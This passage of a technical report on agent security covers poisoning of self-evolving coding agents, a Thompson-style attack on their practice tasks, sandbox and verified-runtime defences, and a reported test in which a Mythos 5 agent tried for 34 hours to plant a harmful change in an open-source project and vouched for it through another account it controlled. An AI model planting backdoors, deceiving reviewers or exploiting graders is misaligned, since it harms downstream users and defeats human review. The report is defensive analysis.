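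The incident shows that separate sandboxes fail to isolate agents that can all write to one service. It does not show an edited tool passing from agent to agent, because mostly information and requests spread through the store. The investigators' counts are approximate, and their data missed a small fraction of the communication.

### A simple model of spread

How far a change travels depends on how many agents load it and how often they pass it on. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each altered agent writes its change to shared state with probability p, and k other agents load each write and become altered too. One altered agent then produces, on average,

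R = pk

further altered agents. Those produce R² more between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected number of altered agents, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With k = 20 and p = 0.02, R is 0.4 and the expected total is about 1.7. With p = 0.1, R is 2, so each generation is on average twice the size of the one before, and the expected total reaches 63 after five further generations. For k = 20, spread changes from dying out to growing at p = 0.05.

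Individual chains vary widely around these averages. Even with p = 0.1, the first altered agent has a 90% chance of writing nothing to shared state, which ends the chain immediately. About 92% of chains eventually die out, and the other 8% keep growing. The chains from twelve separate changes would all die out more than a third of the time, so a run of harmless changes is weak evidence that R is below 1.

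The model leaves out much that matters in practice. The number of agents is finite, and an agent that loads the same change twice counts only once, so growth must slow. Loading a change may have no effect, as when Claude ignored the instruction in jqwik. People find and repair faults, and some agents load a change long after it was written. The reach k differs enormously between a project's notes and a public package, and an average can hide the one store that every agent uses. The value of p also varies. Worms are designed to copy themselves, which pushes p towards 1, and an edit that removes an approval requirement makes later writes more likely.

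A change with a low R can also do a lot of harm. In the date example, B and C never write to the library, so the chain stops with them, but they still send customers wrong invoices and reminders.

### Skills that pass on mistakes

An altered agent does not have to copy a change exactly for its effects to continue. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that learned by writing its own skills. In each round it worked on 50 tasks in a computer terminal. The system then turned records of this work into new skills and loaded the whole collection in the next round. Without any check on admission, the collection after round r was

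M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ S_r

where S_r is the set of new skills. The system wrote S_r with the earlier skills M_{r−1} in the prompt, so a mistake in an old skill could shape new ones that never mentioned it.

The agent solved 46% of the tasks with three skills that people had written for it. Its results rose as it added its own, then fell:

| Round | Skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
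| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the final collection. Deleting the eight harmful skills they had identified as sources recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since round 3. Deleting the descendants of those skills as well brought the recovery to 6.7 points, but this required ancestry records that a real system would not normally have. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git had led to two more, for merging and rebasing. Both remained after the original was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git-related test tasks.

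The data also fit another explanation. A prompt with 179 skills may distract a model even if none of them inherited a mistake, and deleting eight barely shortens it. Deleting the descendants improved results further, which supports inheritance, but it also removed more text. The best and last rounds also differ by only six tasks out of 50, and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues rely instead on the rise and fall over five rounds, which they consider too clear a pattern to be chance. Repeating the whole sequence several times would be a stronger test.

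The paper calls the contamination structurally irreversible, but this is true only if the operator tries to undo it by deleting entries one by one. An operator who had saved the collection from round 3 could reload it, but would lose everything useful the agent learned afterwards. The damage also depended on the type of task. On 200 short tasks that each needed a single command, the agent solved more with all 179 skills (65.5%) than with the original three (57.5%).

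That experiment involved no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same inheritance. *EvoMal, self-poisoning in self-evolving coding agents* (Wu, Zhao, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that begins with a malicious skill in a shared library. The agent retrieves the skill as a template and writes a new one that keeps the harmful part. A check on skills that outsiders submit would miss the new skill, because the agent wrote it.

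### Thompson's compiler and tools that build tools

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and developers commonly use the current version of a compiler to build the next. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how this habit could hide an attack. It needs two changes to a compiler:

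1. When the compiler processes a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords at login, it inserts a backdoor.
2. When the compiler processes its own source code, it inserts both of these changes into the new compiler.

The attacker builds the altered compiler once and then restores the original source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But rebuilding the compiler from this clean source still produces an altered one, because the altered compiler does the building.

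Reading a program's source is not enough to show that it is safe. Developers also have to trust the tool that built it, the tool that built that tool, and so on back to something they have an independent reason to trust. Likewise, if an altered agent writes, builds or reviews the next version of its own harness, that version may inherit the fault. A safer repair starts from an earlier version that developers have reason to trust and uses tools that the altered agent could not write to.

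In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested a version of this attack on three self-modifying systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. The attacker controlled only the practice tasks that the agent used to evaluate and improve itself, not the agent, the harness or the model.

The five tasks each asked for code that fetches a web page over an encrypted connection. Such code normally checks the server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. The practice servers' certificates failed this check, so only code that skipped it could pass the task. Skipping the check can be acceptable for an internal test server, but doing so habitually lets someone who intercepts a connection impersonate any website.

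After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, Roesner and Kohno gave them ten new tasks, three times each. None of these tasks called for skipping the check.

| System | Model | What the agent had added | Insecure solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | A tool that supplies insecure code | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | A tool that was insecure by default in one of two runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
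| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools that were safe by default | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | A written rule | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A written rule | 30 of 30 in one run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A written rule | 30 of 30 in both runs |

Agents in the control runs, which used practice tasks with valid certificates, produced no insecure solutions. The habit also extended to larger jobs in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a package or fetching a user's picture. The contaminated agents wrote insecure code in at least 10 of 15 attempts at these jobs.

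Some rules were conditional. One told the agent to provide a way to turn the check off "when needed", but Sonnet 4.5 applied it to every connection. The Self-Improving Coding Agent also sends each proposed change to three automated reviewers. In the runs with Qwen, all three endorsed the insecure rule because it raised the score.

Roesner and Kohno tested whether the agents' insecure habits would last by letting contaminated agents continue improving on other tasks. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine still wrote insecure code in 28 of 30 attempts after practising on tasks with valid certificates, and in 27 after practising on a general security benchmark to which they had added a certificate task. The number fell to 8 when the tasks explicitly penalised the fault. Thompson's compiler restores its own backdoor, but nothing put this fault back. It stayed because ordinary tasks gave agents without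 it no advantage.

Thompson's attack leaves no trace in the source, but these tools and rules were in the harness, where a human defender could read them. The attack also did not work on every system without changes. The original Darwin Gödel Machine is set up to favour general improvements and discourage fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it did not produce the kind of tool the attack required. Roesner and Kohno had to change its prompt to continue. They ran each combination only once or twice, and most of the evidence concerns this one fault, although attacks on two other security checks also succeeded at least partly. The results are good evidence that a few bad practice tasks can leave a lasting insecure rule, but they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

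### Private copies, separate caches and a single writer

Giving each agent a private copy of what it may edit keeps most of its writes out of shared state, which lowers p in the model. In the date example, A could have changed its own copy of the library to read the day first while B and C kept reading the month first. All three would then have read their dates correctly, since their data used different formats.

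Private copies take more storage and maintenance, and they block useful changes as well as harmful ones. A security fix has to be applied to each copy separately, and copies that nobody updates diverge over time. Sharing a change with other agents requires a separate step, promotion, which copies an accepted change into shared state. The private copies must also include everything the agent loads, because an agent with its own project folder but a shared package cache can still affect other agents through that cache.

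Separate caches close that path, or at least reduce the number of agents it reaches. An operator can give each agent its own cache and delete it when the session ends, which also protects later sessions. If that makes downloads too slow, the agents on one job can share a cache, which limits k to the size of the group. Another option is a common store that agents can read but not write to, with a separate service that adds new packages. In each case, the separation has to cover what agents can see as well as what they can change. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents first noticed one another through traces of other agents' installations, before any of them tried to communicate.

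Some state has to stay shared, such as a team's settings or a company's own libraries. The operator can let many agents read it but let only one authorised person or service write to it. Agents propose changes, and that person or service decides whether to make them. Hash pinning and signatures help readers reject copies from anyone else.

*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that shows what this arrangement can prevent. During a cybersecurity exercise with the provider's safeguards turned off, an agent running Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get a harmful change into an unrelated public software project. Had the project accepted the change, it would have reached the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers. But the agent could only propose the change.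 A bystander read it and publicly warned about it, and the maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

This protection depends on the writer's judgement. Counting favourable reviews would have been misleading, because the agent had denied the warning and used another account it controlled to vouch for its own work. The writer's access also makes it a valuable target, because any harmful change it accepts reaches every reader. By Thompson's argument, the tools it uses to inspect and build a change must come from somewhere the agents cannot write to.

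## Sandboxes that limit where an agent can write

Private copies and a single authorised writer protect shared state only if something stops the other agents from editing the original. An instruction in the prompt is a weak barrier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model failed to follow an explicit instruction from its user. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces write limits on every program the agent starts, whatever the model outputs.

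### One attempted write

Suppose that in the date example the operator allows agent A to change only the sales report's folder. A runs a script that tries to open the shared library's file for writing.

The harness is the first component that can block the command, either by checking it against a list of forbidden patterns or by showing it to the user. But the command contains only the script's name, so neither check can reveal that running it will change the library. In 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter failed because it examined a command's text rather than its effect.

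If the harness allows the command, the harness starts a new process, and the script makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the file. On Linux, any one of several mechanisms can block this request.

A system-call filter checks each request as it enters the kernel. The usual Linux filter, seccomp, can check which call the process made and the numbers passed with it, but not a file's path, because the process supplies only the memory address where the path is stored. Seccomp can therefore block whole kinds of request, but it can't allow writes to the report while forbidding writes to the library. According to a third-party guide hosted by Mintlify, Codex uses seccomp to block network operations and attempts to gain extra privileges.

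The kernel then looks up the path in the process's mount namespace, which is its private view of the file tree. On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed all build this view with a tool called Bubblewrap before the command starts. Codex mounts the whole file system as read-only, then mounts the project folder over it as writable (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*). The date library is outside the project folder, so A's write fails with the message "Read-only file system". Agents B and C can still load the library, and a developer working outside the sandbox can still update it.

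File ownership is a much older check. Each file has an owner and separate permissions for the owner, a group and everyone else. Since an agent usually has its user's permissions, this check would stop A only if another account owned the library and A's account had no permission to write to it. Administrators can normally override these permissions.

Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up access rights for itself and every process it starts afterwards. Its rules list folders and what the process may do below each one. If the harness allows writes only below the report's folder, the kernel refuses A's write even where ownership and mounts would permit it. A process can add Landlock restrictions but never remove them, so it must be restarted to get wider access. Codex now uses Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and keeps Landlock as a fallback for some systems, according to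 OpenAI's *Permissions*.

On macOS, Seatbelt checks each operation against a profile. Vaughan's simplified profile for Codex denies everything by default, then allows all reads, as well as writes inside the project folder except to `.git` and `.codex`. It also denies all network access. No rule allows a write to the date library, so macOS refuses it. InfoQ (2026) reports that on Windows, OpenAI created an artificial identity, `sandbox-write`, and gave it write permission only in chosen folders. A write then requires both the user and this identity to have permission.

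A user-space kernel such as gVisor sits between the script and the host's kernel. gVisor handles the script's system calls and makes a smaller range of requests to the host. The script can access only the files that the operator has made available, and the operator can make the library read-only or leave it out.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel and virtual disk. An agent inside it could overwrite a library without changing the host's copy, unless the operator had shared that library's folder with the virtual machine.

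| Mechanism | What it checks | Does the agent share the host's kernel? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File ownership | The process's account and the file's permissions | Yes | Requires a separate account to restrict an agent more than its user |
| Read-only mount in a namespace | Whether the path is visible and on a writable mount | Yes | Changing the visible paths requires a new sandbox |
| Landlock | Whether a rule allows the action below that folder | Yes | Loosening a rule requires a restart of the process |
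| System-call filter | The type of request and its numerical arguments | Yes | Can break programs that need a blocked call |
| Seatbelt | The operation and path, against a profile | Yes | Some command-line tools fail to verify encrypted connections |
| gVisor | Each system call, in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Partly, through a narrower interface | Slower system calls and file access; some programs do not run |
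| Virtual machine | Access to virtual hardware such as disks | No | Memory and start-up time for a second system; files must be copied or shared |

Sandboxing mechanisms that share the host's kernel can fail if that kernel has an exploitable bug. Zed's *Sandboxing* notes that operating systems have had bugs in their security features. A virtual machine reduces this risk, but the software that runs it can also have bugs.

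OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, which runs programs in a disposable virtual machine, but rejected it for Codex. According to InfoQ, it did so because Codex needs direct access to the developer's own files and tools, and because some editions of Windows do not include Windows Sandbox. An operator can provide that access by sharing folders with a virtual machine, but the agent can then change the contents of any folder shared as writable.

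The lighter mechanisms may not slow an agent much. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower, but gives no measurements.

Path-based rules are also weak because an agent that can write to a folder may be able to change which file a path inside it leads to. On Linux, Zed therefore opens each approved path and keeps hold of the file or folder it finds there, so the permission stays with that file or folder even if the path later leads elsewhere. Zed can't guarantee this for projects stored on a Windows drive, although its developers failed to exploit the weakness in tests.

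### What Claude Code, Codex and Zed allow

Codex turns on its sandbox by default, but Claude Code's sandbox stays off until a user or an organisation enables it. The following defaults apply when the sandbox is on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write to | Working folder, folders the user has added, a temporary directory | Workspace and temporary directories | Open project folders, a temporary location |
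| Can read | Whole computer, except certain denied directories | Whole computer, in Vaughan's simplified profile | Most of the file system |
| Network | No hosts until the user or a rule allows them | Off | Off until the user approves access |
| Read-only inside the project | Agent settings, skills and hooks; shell start-up files; editor settings; Git's hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` | All Git data |
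| If the sandbox cannot enforce the limits | Runs commands without it | Refuses the command | On Linux, may run the command without it and show a warning |

The last row matters because Claude Code may run unsandboxed even after a developer has turned the sandbox on, for example if Bubblewrap is missing. Anthropic provides a setting that stops Claude Code from starting in that case. On Windows, Claude Code has no native sandbox, and Zed's works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

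Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in editing tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain events) and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

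### Settings and hooks in an editable folder

Permission to write to a folder normally covers everything in it, including files that control other programs. A project folder can contain the agent's own settings. A command that can edit these settings might grant itself more permissions, as Anthropic explains, or add a hook or tool server that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. Some harnesses lock their settings at start-up, but that protects only the current session.

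Git also has hooks, which are scripts that it keeps in `.git` and runs at events such as a commit. If A could change one of these scripts, the script would run with the developer's full permissions at their next commit. A could then cause effects outside its permitted folder while writing only inside it.

Claude Code protects Git's hooks and configuration but leaves the rest of `.git` writable, so the agent can commit its work inside the sandbox. Codex and Zed make all Git data read-only, which prevents the agent from damaging the version history but is less convenient because commits have to run outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder, which an unrestricted agent can delete. A copy on another server makes the extra protection less important, except for commits that the developer has not yet pushed.

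These protections override broader permissions. Zed keeps Git data read-only in the sandbox even when the user approves writes everywhere else. In Claude Code, granting permission for an individual path doesn't lift the protection. A user can remove it only by turning off file isolation altogether, which the settings in a project's own folder can't do.

Protecting a file that does not exist yet takes an extra step. On Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only placeholder where a protected file would be, and removes it when the command ends. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays behind, and Claude Code may no longer be able to save a permission choice there.

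A list of protected paths also needs updating as people adopt new tools. Claude Code's list does not include Codex's settings folder, and Codex's does not include Claude Code's. A team that uses both agents on one project should therefore add the missing paths itself.

### File limits and network limits

All three products let an agent read files far outside the project. Anthropic says Claude Code's default read access includes credential files, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. An agent could read a private key, and only the network limit would stop it from sending the key to someone else. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox would remove much of this risk.

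Limits on network access also depend on limits on writing. An agent with no network access but unlimited write access could change a program that does have network access, then wait for someone to run it. Anthropic therefore advises users who loosen one limit to check that they have not undone the other.

Some permissions belong to both categories. Programs on one machine often communicate through local sockets. An agent with access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively controls the host, even though this access can look like a minor network permission. This is because Docker carries out the agent's requests with its own privileges. Zed blocks local sockets for sandboxed commands.

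An allowed website may also accept uploads. Claude Code sends its network traffic through a proxy that checks the requested host name but by default does not inspect encrypted content. Anthropic warns that allowing a large site such as github.com can let data leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026, agents in separate sandboxes used an approved package store to exchange messages. Operators should therefore count every allowed service that accepts data as part of the agent's write scope.

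### Files written inside and run outside

Even if a sandbox enforces every rule correctly, a trusted program outside it can later run a file that the agent was allowed to write in its project folder. Zed says this of its own product, and its examples include build instructions that a developer runs in an ordinary terminal and project code that the editor's analysis tools run automatically. OpenAI gives a similar warning about scripts, build steps and shared folders.

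The gap exists because the sandbox limits a process, and those limits do not carry over to the files the process writes. Protecting more paths can narrow the gap but not close it, because the user often wants the agent to edit source code, tests and build instructions.

One safeguard is to run builds and tests in the sandbox too, so that a harmful build step faces the same limits as the agent that wrote it. This protection ends when the software is deployed outside the sandbox, and it fails if an editor outside the sandbox runs the code first. Sandboxing builds and tests can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that did not fit the task, including some that blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors.

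Users may exempt commands that do not work inside a sandbox, such as Docker in Claude Code's. Anthropic warns that if an exempted command acts on a file in the working folder, the agent can write the file and then run it outside the sandbox. An exemption is safer when it covers one narrow command whose input the agent cannot edit.

Another reply is to review files before they leave the sandbox. Zed recommends reading the changes before a commit, which is practical for a short edit to readable code. But Git's usual diff leaves out ignored files, which often include installed libraries and build results. If A had edited a private copy of the date library in an ignored folder, the review might not show the edit. A review at commit time can also come too late, because a build or an editor may already have run the new files. To prevent this, the agent has to work on a separate copy that programs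 outside the sandbox do not use until the review is complete.

### Causes in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. A report could have several causes.

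| Source of the failure | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All causes | 168 |
| | Wrong goal, wrong scope or incorrect use of a tool | 130 |
| | Instruction ignored, or lost from a long conversation | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness | All causes | 218 |
| | Guardrail failed | 147 |
| | Fixed policy too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User | All causes | 105 |
| | Actions approved automatically | 80 |
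| | Approval request did not show the effect | 31 |

The most common guardrail failure, which appeared in 77 reports, was that rules for the harness's built-in tools did not apply to shell commands. An agent that couldn't edit a file with the editing tool could still change it from the shell. An operating-system sandbox prevents this for files outside the agent's write scope, because it checks which file is being changed, regardless of which program made the request.

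Some of the reports concern the agent's own runtime. One agent damaged a settings file while installing a tool server and then deleted the file, which erased the configuration of every other server. Another removed the whole set of build tools while trying to fix a missing file that a build needed.

The location of the harm gives a rough idea of how much a sandbox could prevent. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% affected something outside the project. The other 58% affected only the project itself, where the default limits of Claude Code, Codex and Zed allow most writes. These are shares of public reports, not of ordinary use. The counts also depend on how the researchers define each cause. An earlier draft by Zhong and colleagues attributed 226 reports to the harness, eight more than the final version.

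### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and gives it as one reason for using a sandbox, since commands that stay within fixed limits can run without approval. Zhong and colleagues write that a session can produce hundreds of approval requests, and that some users respond by turning on "YOLO mode", in which the harness approves everything.

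The prompts are also hard to judge. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex produced a script with extra checks and offered to stop asking for approval to run a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted would also have approved later edits to other files.

In the 80 reports of automatic approval, nobody was checking the actions when something went wrong. Fatigue may not have been the reason, because some users may choose automatic approval from the start for convenience. Researchers could test for fatigue directly by giving groups of users different numbers of harmless requests before a harmful one and comparing how often each group approves it.

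Sandboxes reduce approval prompts for commands that stay within their limits. When a sandbox blocks a command, however, the harness may show a new prompt for permission to rerun it without those limits. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts like these push users to disable the sandbox.

In Claude Code, an existing rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A rule a user created to avoid interruptions can therefore lift the file limits on that command without another prompt. Users and organisations can turn off these retries, but they then have to run some commands themselves.

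Codex can send approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of to the user. According to OpenAI, this agent reviews only actions that already need approval, and under its policy it denies those with critical risk. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. This avoids interrupting the user, but it uses extra model calls and depends on another model to recognise a harmful request.

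### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that lets an agent make changes without immediately altering the original files. If A edited the date library under YoloFS, the process would be as follows:

1. A's command opens the library file for writing. YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and directs A to the copy.
2. A map in memory, called the override tree, records that the library's path now leads to this copy. A sees its edit, while B and C, running outside YoloFS, still read the original.
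3. YoloFS records the change in a journal. After the command ends, it takes a snapshot and shows A which files changed.
4. If A notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned version so that the user can still examine it.
5. The user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the original files or discards them. A has no authority to do either.

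YoloFS deletes a file by marking its path as absent in the override tree, leaving the original in place. It renames a file by pointing the new path to the same contents, so it does not have to copy a large file.

Staging keeps unreviewed files away from outside programs, which addresses the gap that Zed describes. But it can't undo the agent reading a secret or sending a message to a remote service. For sensitive files, YoloFS can pause the command and ask the user before allowing access. YoloFS names the file and the operation, and the user can save the answer as a rule that applies to any command using that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The agent can't change the rules or answer its own requests.

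### Measured effects on safety and prompts

The safety test used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the harm in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they stayed staged, so the original files were safe until a user approved the changes.

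Two of the three accepted changes replaced or reset configuration files, and the model treated the results as normal. Changes to an agent's own runtime may look equally ordinary and be accepted too. In the date example, A edited the library deliberately, so a list of changed files would give it no reason to revert the edit. Self-correction is most likely to help with accidental changes, while catching deliberate ones depends on the user's review.

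The test projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them small to make unexpected changes easier to notice. The result therefore shows that self-correction is possible, but it may overstate how well it would work in a large project.

To measure permission prompts, the researchers used 112 routine tasks, each with one file operation. A program acted in place of the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" when that option was available.

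| Configuration | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission prompts by more than half. Codex needed equally few with an ordinary sandbox as Claude Code did with YoloFS, so much of the gain may come from letting the agent work freely inside the project. Claude Code asked for permission to run most shell commands in this test, which suggests that its own sandbox was off. A comparison with that sandbox on would show how much YoloFS adds.

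Staging slowed the system only slightly. Read and write speeds for staged files were within about 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the main added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

YoloFS relies on a person to review the changes, but a person couldn't read through that many. The experiments did not test whether reviewers would catch a harmful edit in a long list, or whether they would begin to approve whole sessions as readily as they approve single commands. An operator could help by shortening the list, for example by discarding build results automatically and asking for review only of source code, settings and libraries, provided that the agent can't decide which files fall into each group.

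## Read-only and verified runtimes

Reviewers have fewer changes to examine if most of the runtime can't change while the agent works. An agent needs to run its operating system, shared libraries and harness but rarely needs to edit them, so an operator can usually make all three read-only. Vendors use "immutable" for several arrangements that differ in which changes they prevent and when.

### Four meanings of "immutable"

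"Read-only" sometimes means only that the agent can't write to a file. An administrator or an update program can still edit it at any time.

Immutability can also have a stricter sense, in which an authorised party replaces a whole image and nobody edits it in place. Developers build a new image from a written list of its contents, start new machines or containers from it and shut down the old ones. Exo, by Krentsel and colleagues, handles harness code this way, using a protected program to build each new version and swap it in.

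A third usage refers to verified content. A program computes a hash of the content, a short number (32 bytes with the common SHA-256 method) that changes if any part of the content changes. The program refuses the content if this hash differs from one recorded earlier.

Finally, the word can describe a policy that nobody can loosen while the sandbox is running. The policy lists what the agent may read, write and reach. The agent can still change any file that the policy makes writable.

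In the invented date example, agent A edited the shared library on Wednesday at 14:10. B loaded the edit at 18:00, and C loaded it after a restart on Saturday at 02:00. The outcome would have depended on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | A's edit | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A can't write to the library | Fails at 14:10 | Unaffected |
| New image every midnight; all three agents share a writable disk | Succeeds, then disappears at midnight | B prints wrong due dates at 18:00; C never loads the edit |
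| New image every midnight; each agent has its own container | Changes only A's copy, then disappears at midnight | Unaffected |
| Each program checks the library's hash before loading it | Succeeds, but A's test fails at 14:12 if it uses the same check | B stops at 18:00 and sends no invoices; C stops on Saturday |
| Fixed policy that makes the shared folder writable | Succeeds | Same errors as with no protection |

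Denying write access stops the change earliest. The hash check acts later and results in missing invoices instead of wrong ones, which is usually better because someone is likely to notice the same evening. The fixed policy helps only if its author left the shared folder off the list of writable paths, since A can't then add it.

Replacing the image works only if A could not write to the image's source. If the company had replaced the image every night with the one it saved on Wednesday night, after A's edit, it would have reinstalled the fault each time.

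None of these arrangements repairs the sales report, for which A would still need a private copy of the library.

### How a hash tree verifies an image

Linux's dm-verity feature checks the hash of each disk block when a program reads it. Hashing a whole operating system before use, as a program can do with a small file, would mean reading several gigabytes before anything could start. The hashes form a tree, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page.

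Take an image of 4 GiB, divided into 1,048,576 blocks of 4 KiB. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 hashes. A tool builds the tree from the bottom:

1. It hashes every data block. The 1,048,576 hashes fill 8,192 blocks.
2. It hashes each of those 8,192 blocks. The results fill 64 blocks.
3. It hashes each of those 64 blocks. The results fit in a single block, the root block.
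4. It hashes the root block. The result is the root hash, which is 32 bytes long.

The tree takes up 8,192 + 64 + 1 = 8,257 blocks, or about 32 MiB, which is 0.8% of the image's size.

Suppose someone alters one byte of a library in data block 300,000, counting from zero. The correct hash of that block is entry 96 in hash block 2,343 on the lowest level of the tree. When a program next reads the library, the kernel hashes data block 300,000 and returns an error because the result differs from entry 96. The program never receives the altered code, and the rest of the image stays readable.

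An attacker could replace entry 96 with the hash of the altered block, but that changes hash block 2,343, whose hash is entry 39 in block 18 on the next level. Correcting entry 39 changes block 18, whose hash is entry 18 in the root block, and correcting entry 18 changes the root hash. A computer can make all these corrections almost instantly, so the tree alone doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite it. The protection comes from comparing the resulting root hash with one that the attacker can't change. The documentation says that "there is no other authenticity beyond this point".

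An operator should therefore keep the root hash where the agent can't write, for example in start-up settings that the machine verifies before it loads the operating system. The kernel can also require the root hash to be signed with a key it trusts, checking the signature against keys built into the kernel, but only if it was built with that option. Without either safeguard, an agent that could change both the disk and the recorded root hash could make an altered image pass verification.

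With dm-verity, the kernel verifies a block when it reads the block from disk into memory, so an altered block can go unnoticed for months if no program reads it. The protection also depends on which options are on. One option, meant for slow devices, checks each data block only the first time it is read from disk. This catches changes made while the system was off but misses changes made after that check. Another option logs the corruption but lets the read go ahead, so the altered code still runs.

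A device under dm-verity is read-only, so an agent's ordinary attempt to edit a file fails before any hash is checked. This alone stops most edits a sandboxed agent would attempt. Hash verification detects changes that bypass the file system, such as those made by a process with administrator access to the raw disk or by someone who can alter the stored image.

A related feature, fs-verity, applies the same method to single files. According to documentation hosted by AlmaLinux, the file system builds a hash tree for the file, makes the file read-only and verifies every read. This suits machines where only some files should stay fixed. But fs-verity doesn't protect the file's name. An agent that can write to the folder may be able to replace the file with another of the same name, so the program that loads the file must also check that the root hash matches the expected one.

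A matching hash shows only that content has not changed since someone recorded the hash. The content may have been wrong already. If the company in the date example had built a hash tree from its Wednesday night image, the kernel would have accepted A's edit as valid on every machine started from that image.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own harness while a protected core grades the results. The system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a file in the core. Blocking edits did not correct faults already in the graders, which the operator had written, and agents could exploit two of the graders for a full round before the operator fixed them.

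### What hashes, signatures, provenance and attestation prove

Shared libraries usually come from outside the organisation, so the operator also needs evidence about what goes into an image. A lock file lists the packages a project uses, with an exact version and a hash for each. The package manager computes the hash of each package it downloads and refuses to install the package if the hash differs from the one listed. A match proves that the download is identical to the one someone recorded earlier, so an altered copy in a cache or on a company server would be rejected.

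But the package manager normally checks the download, not the installed files that programs later load. In the date example, A edited the library after installation, so a correct lock file would not have revealed the change. Lock files are also usually in the project folder, where an agent can update a version and its hash together. The check is much stronger when a separate build service uses a copy of the lock file that the agent can't edit.

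A signature adds evidence of a package's origin. The publisher signs the package with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this content. That doesn't prove the holder is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. An old version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so the installer needs a separate check to refuse downgrades.

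An authentic package can still contain hidden instructions to AI agents. Jacobs describes such a release of the testing library jqwik. It came from the library's own developer, so anyone checking its hash or signature would have found an authentic, unaltered package. A project pinned to an earlier version would not have received the instruction until someone updated the pin.

Build provenance is a build service's signed record of the source code and instructions it used to build a package. It helps users detect a package built on a private computer from code that never appeared in the public project, but it doesn't show that the public source is safe. An attacker who controls the build service could also produce an altered package with a valid record. The service's own compiler and libraries need a trustworthy origin too, which is Thompson's problem again.

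Remote attestation provides evidence about a running machine. It relies on a security chip with a register that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. The process has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip.
2. The chip combines that hash with the value already in the register, R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined together.
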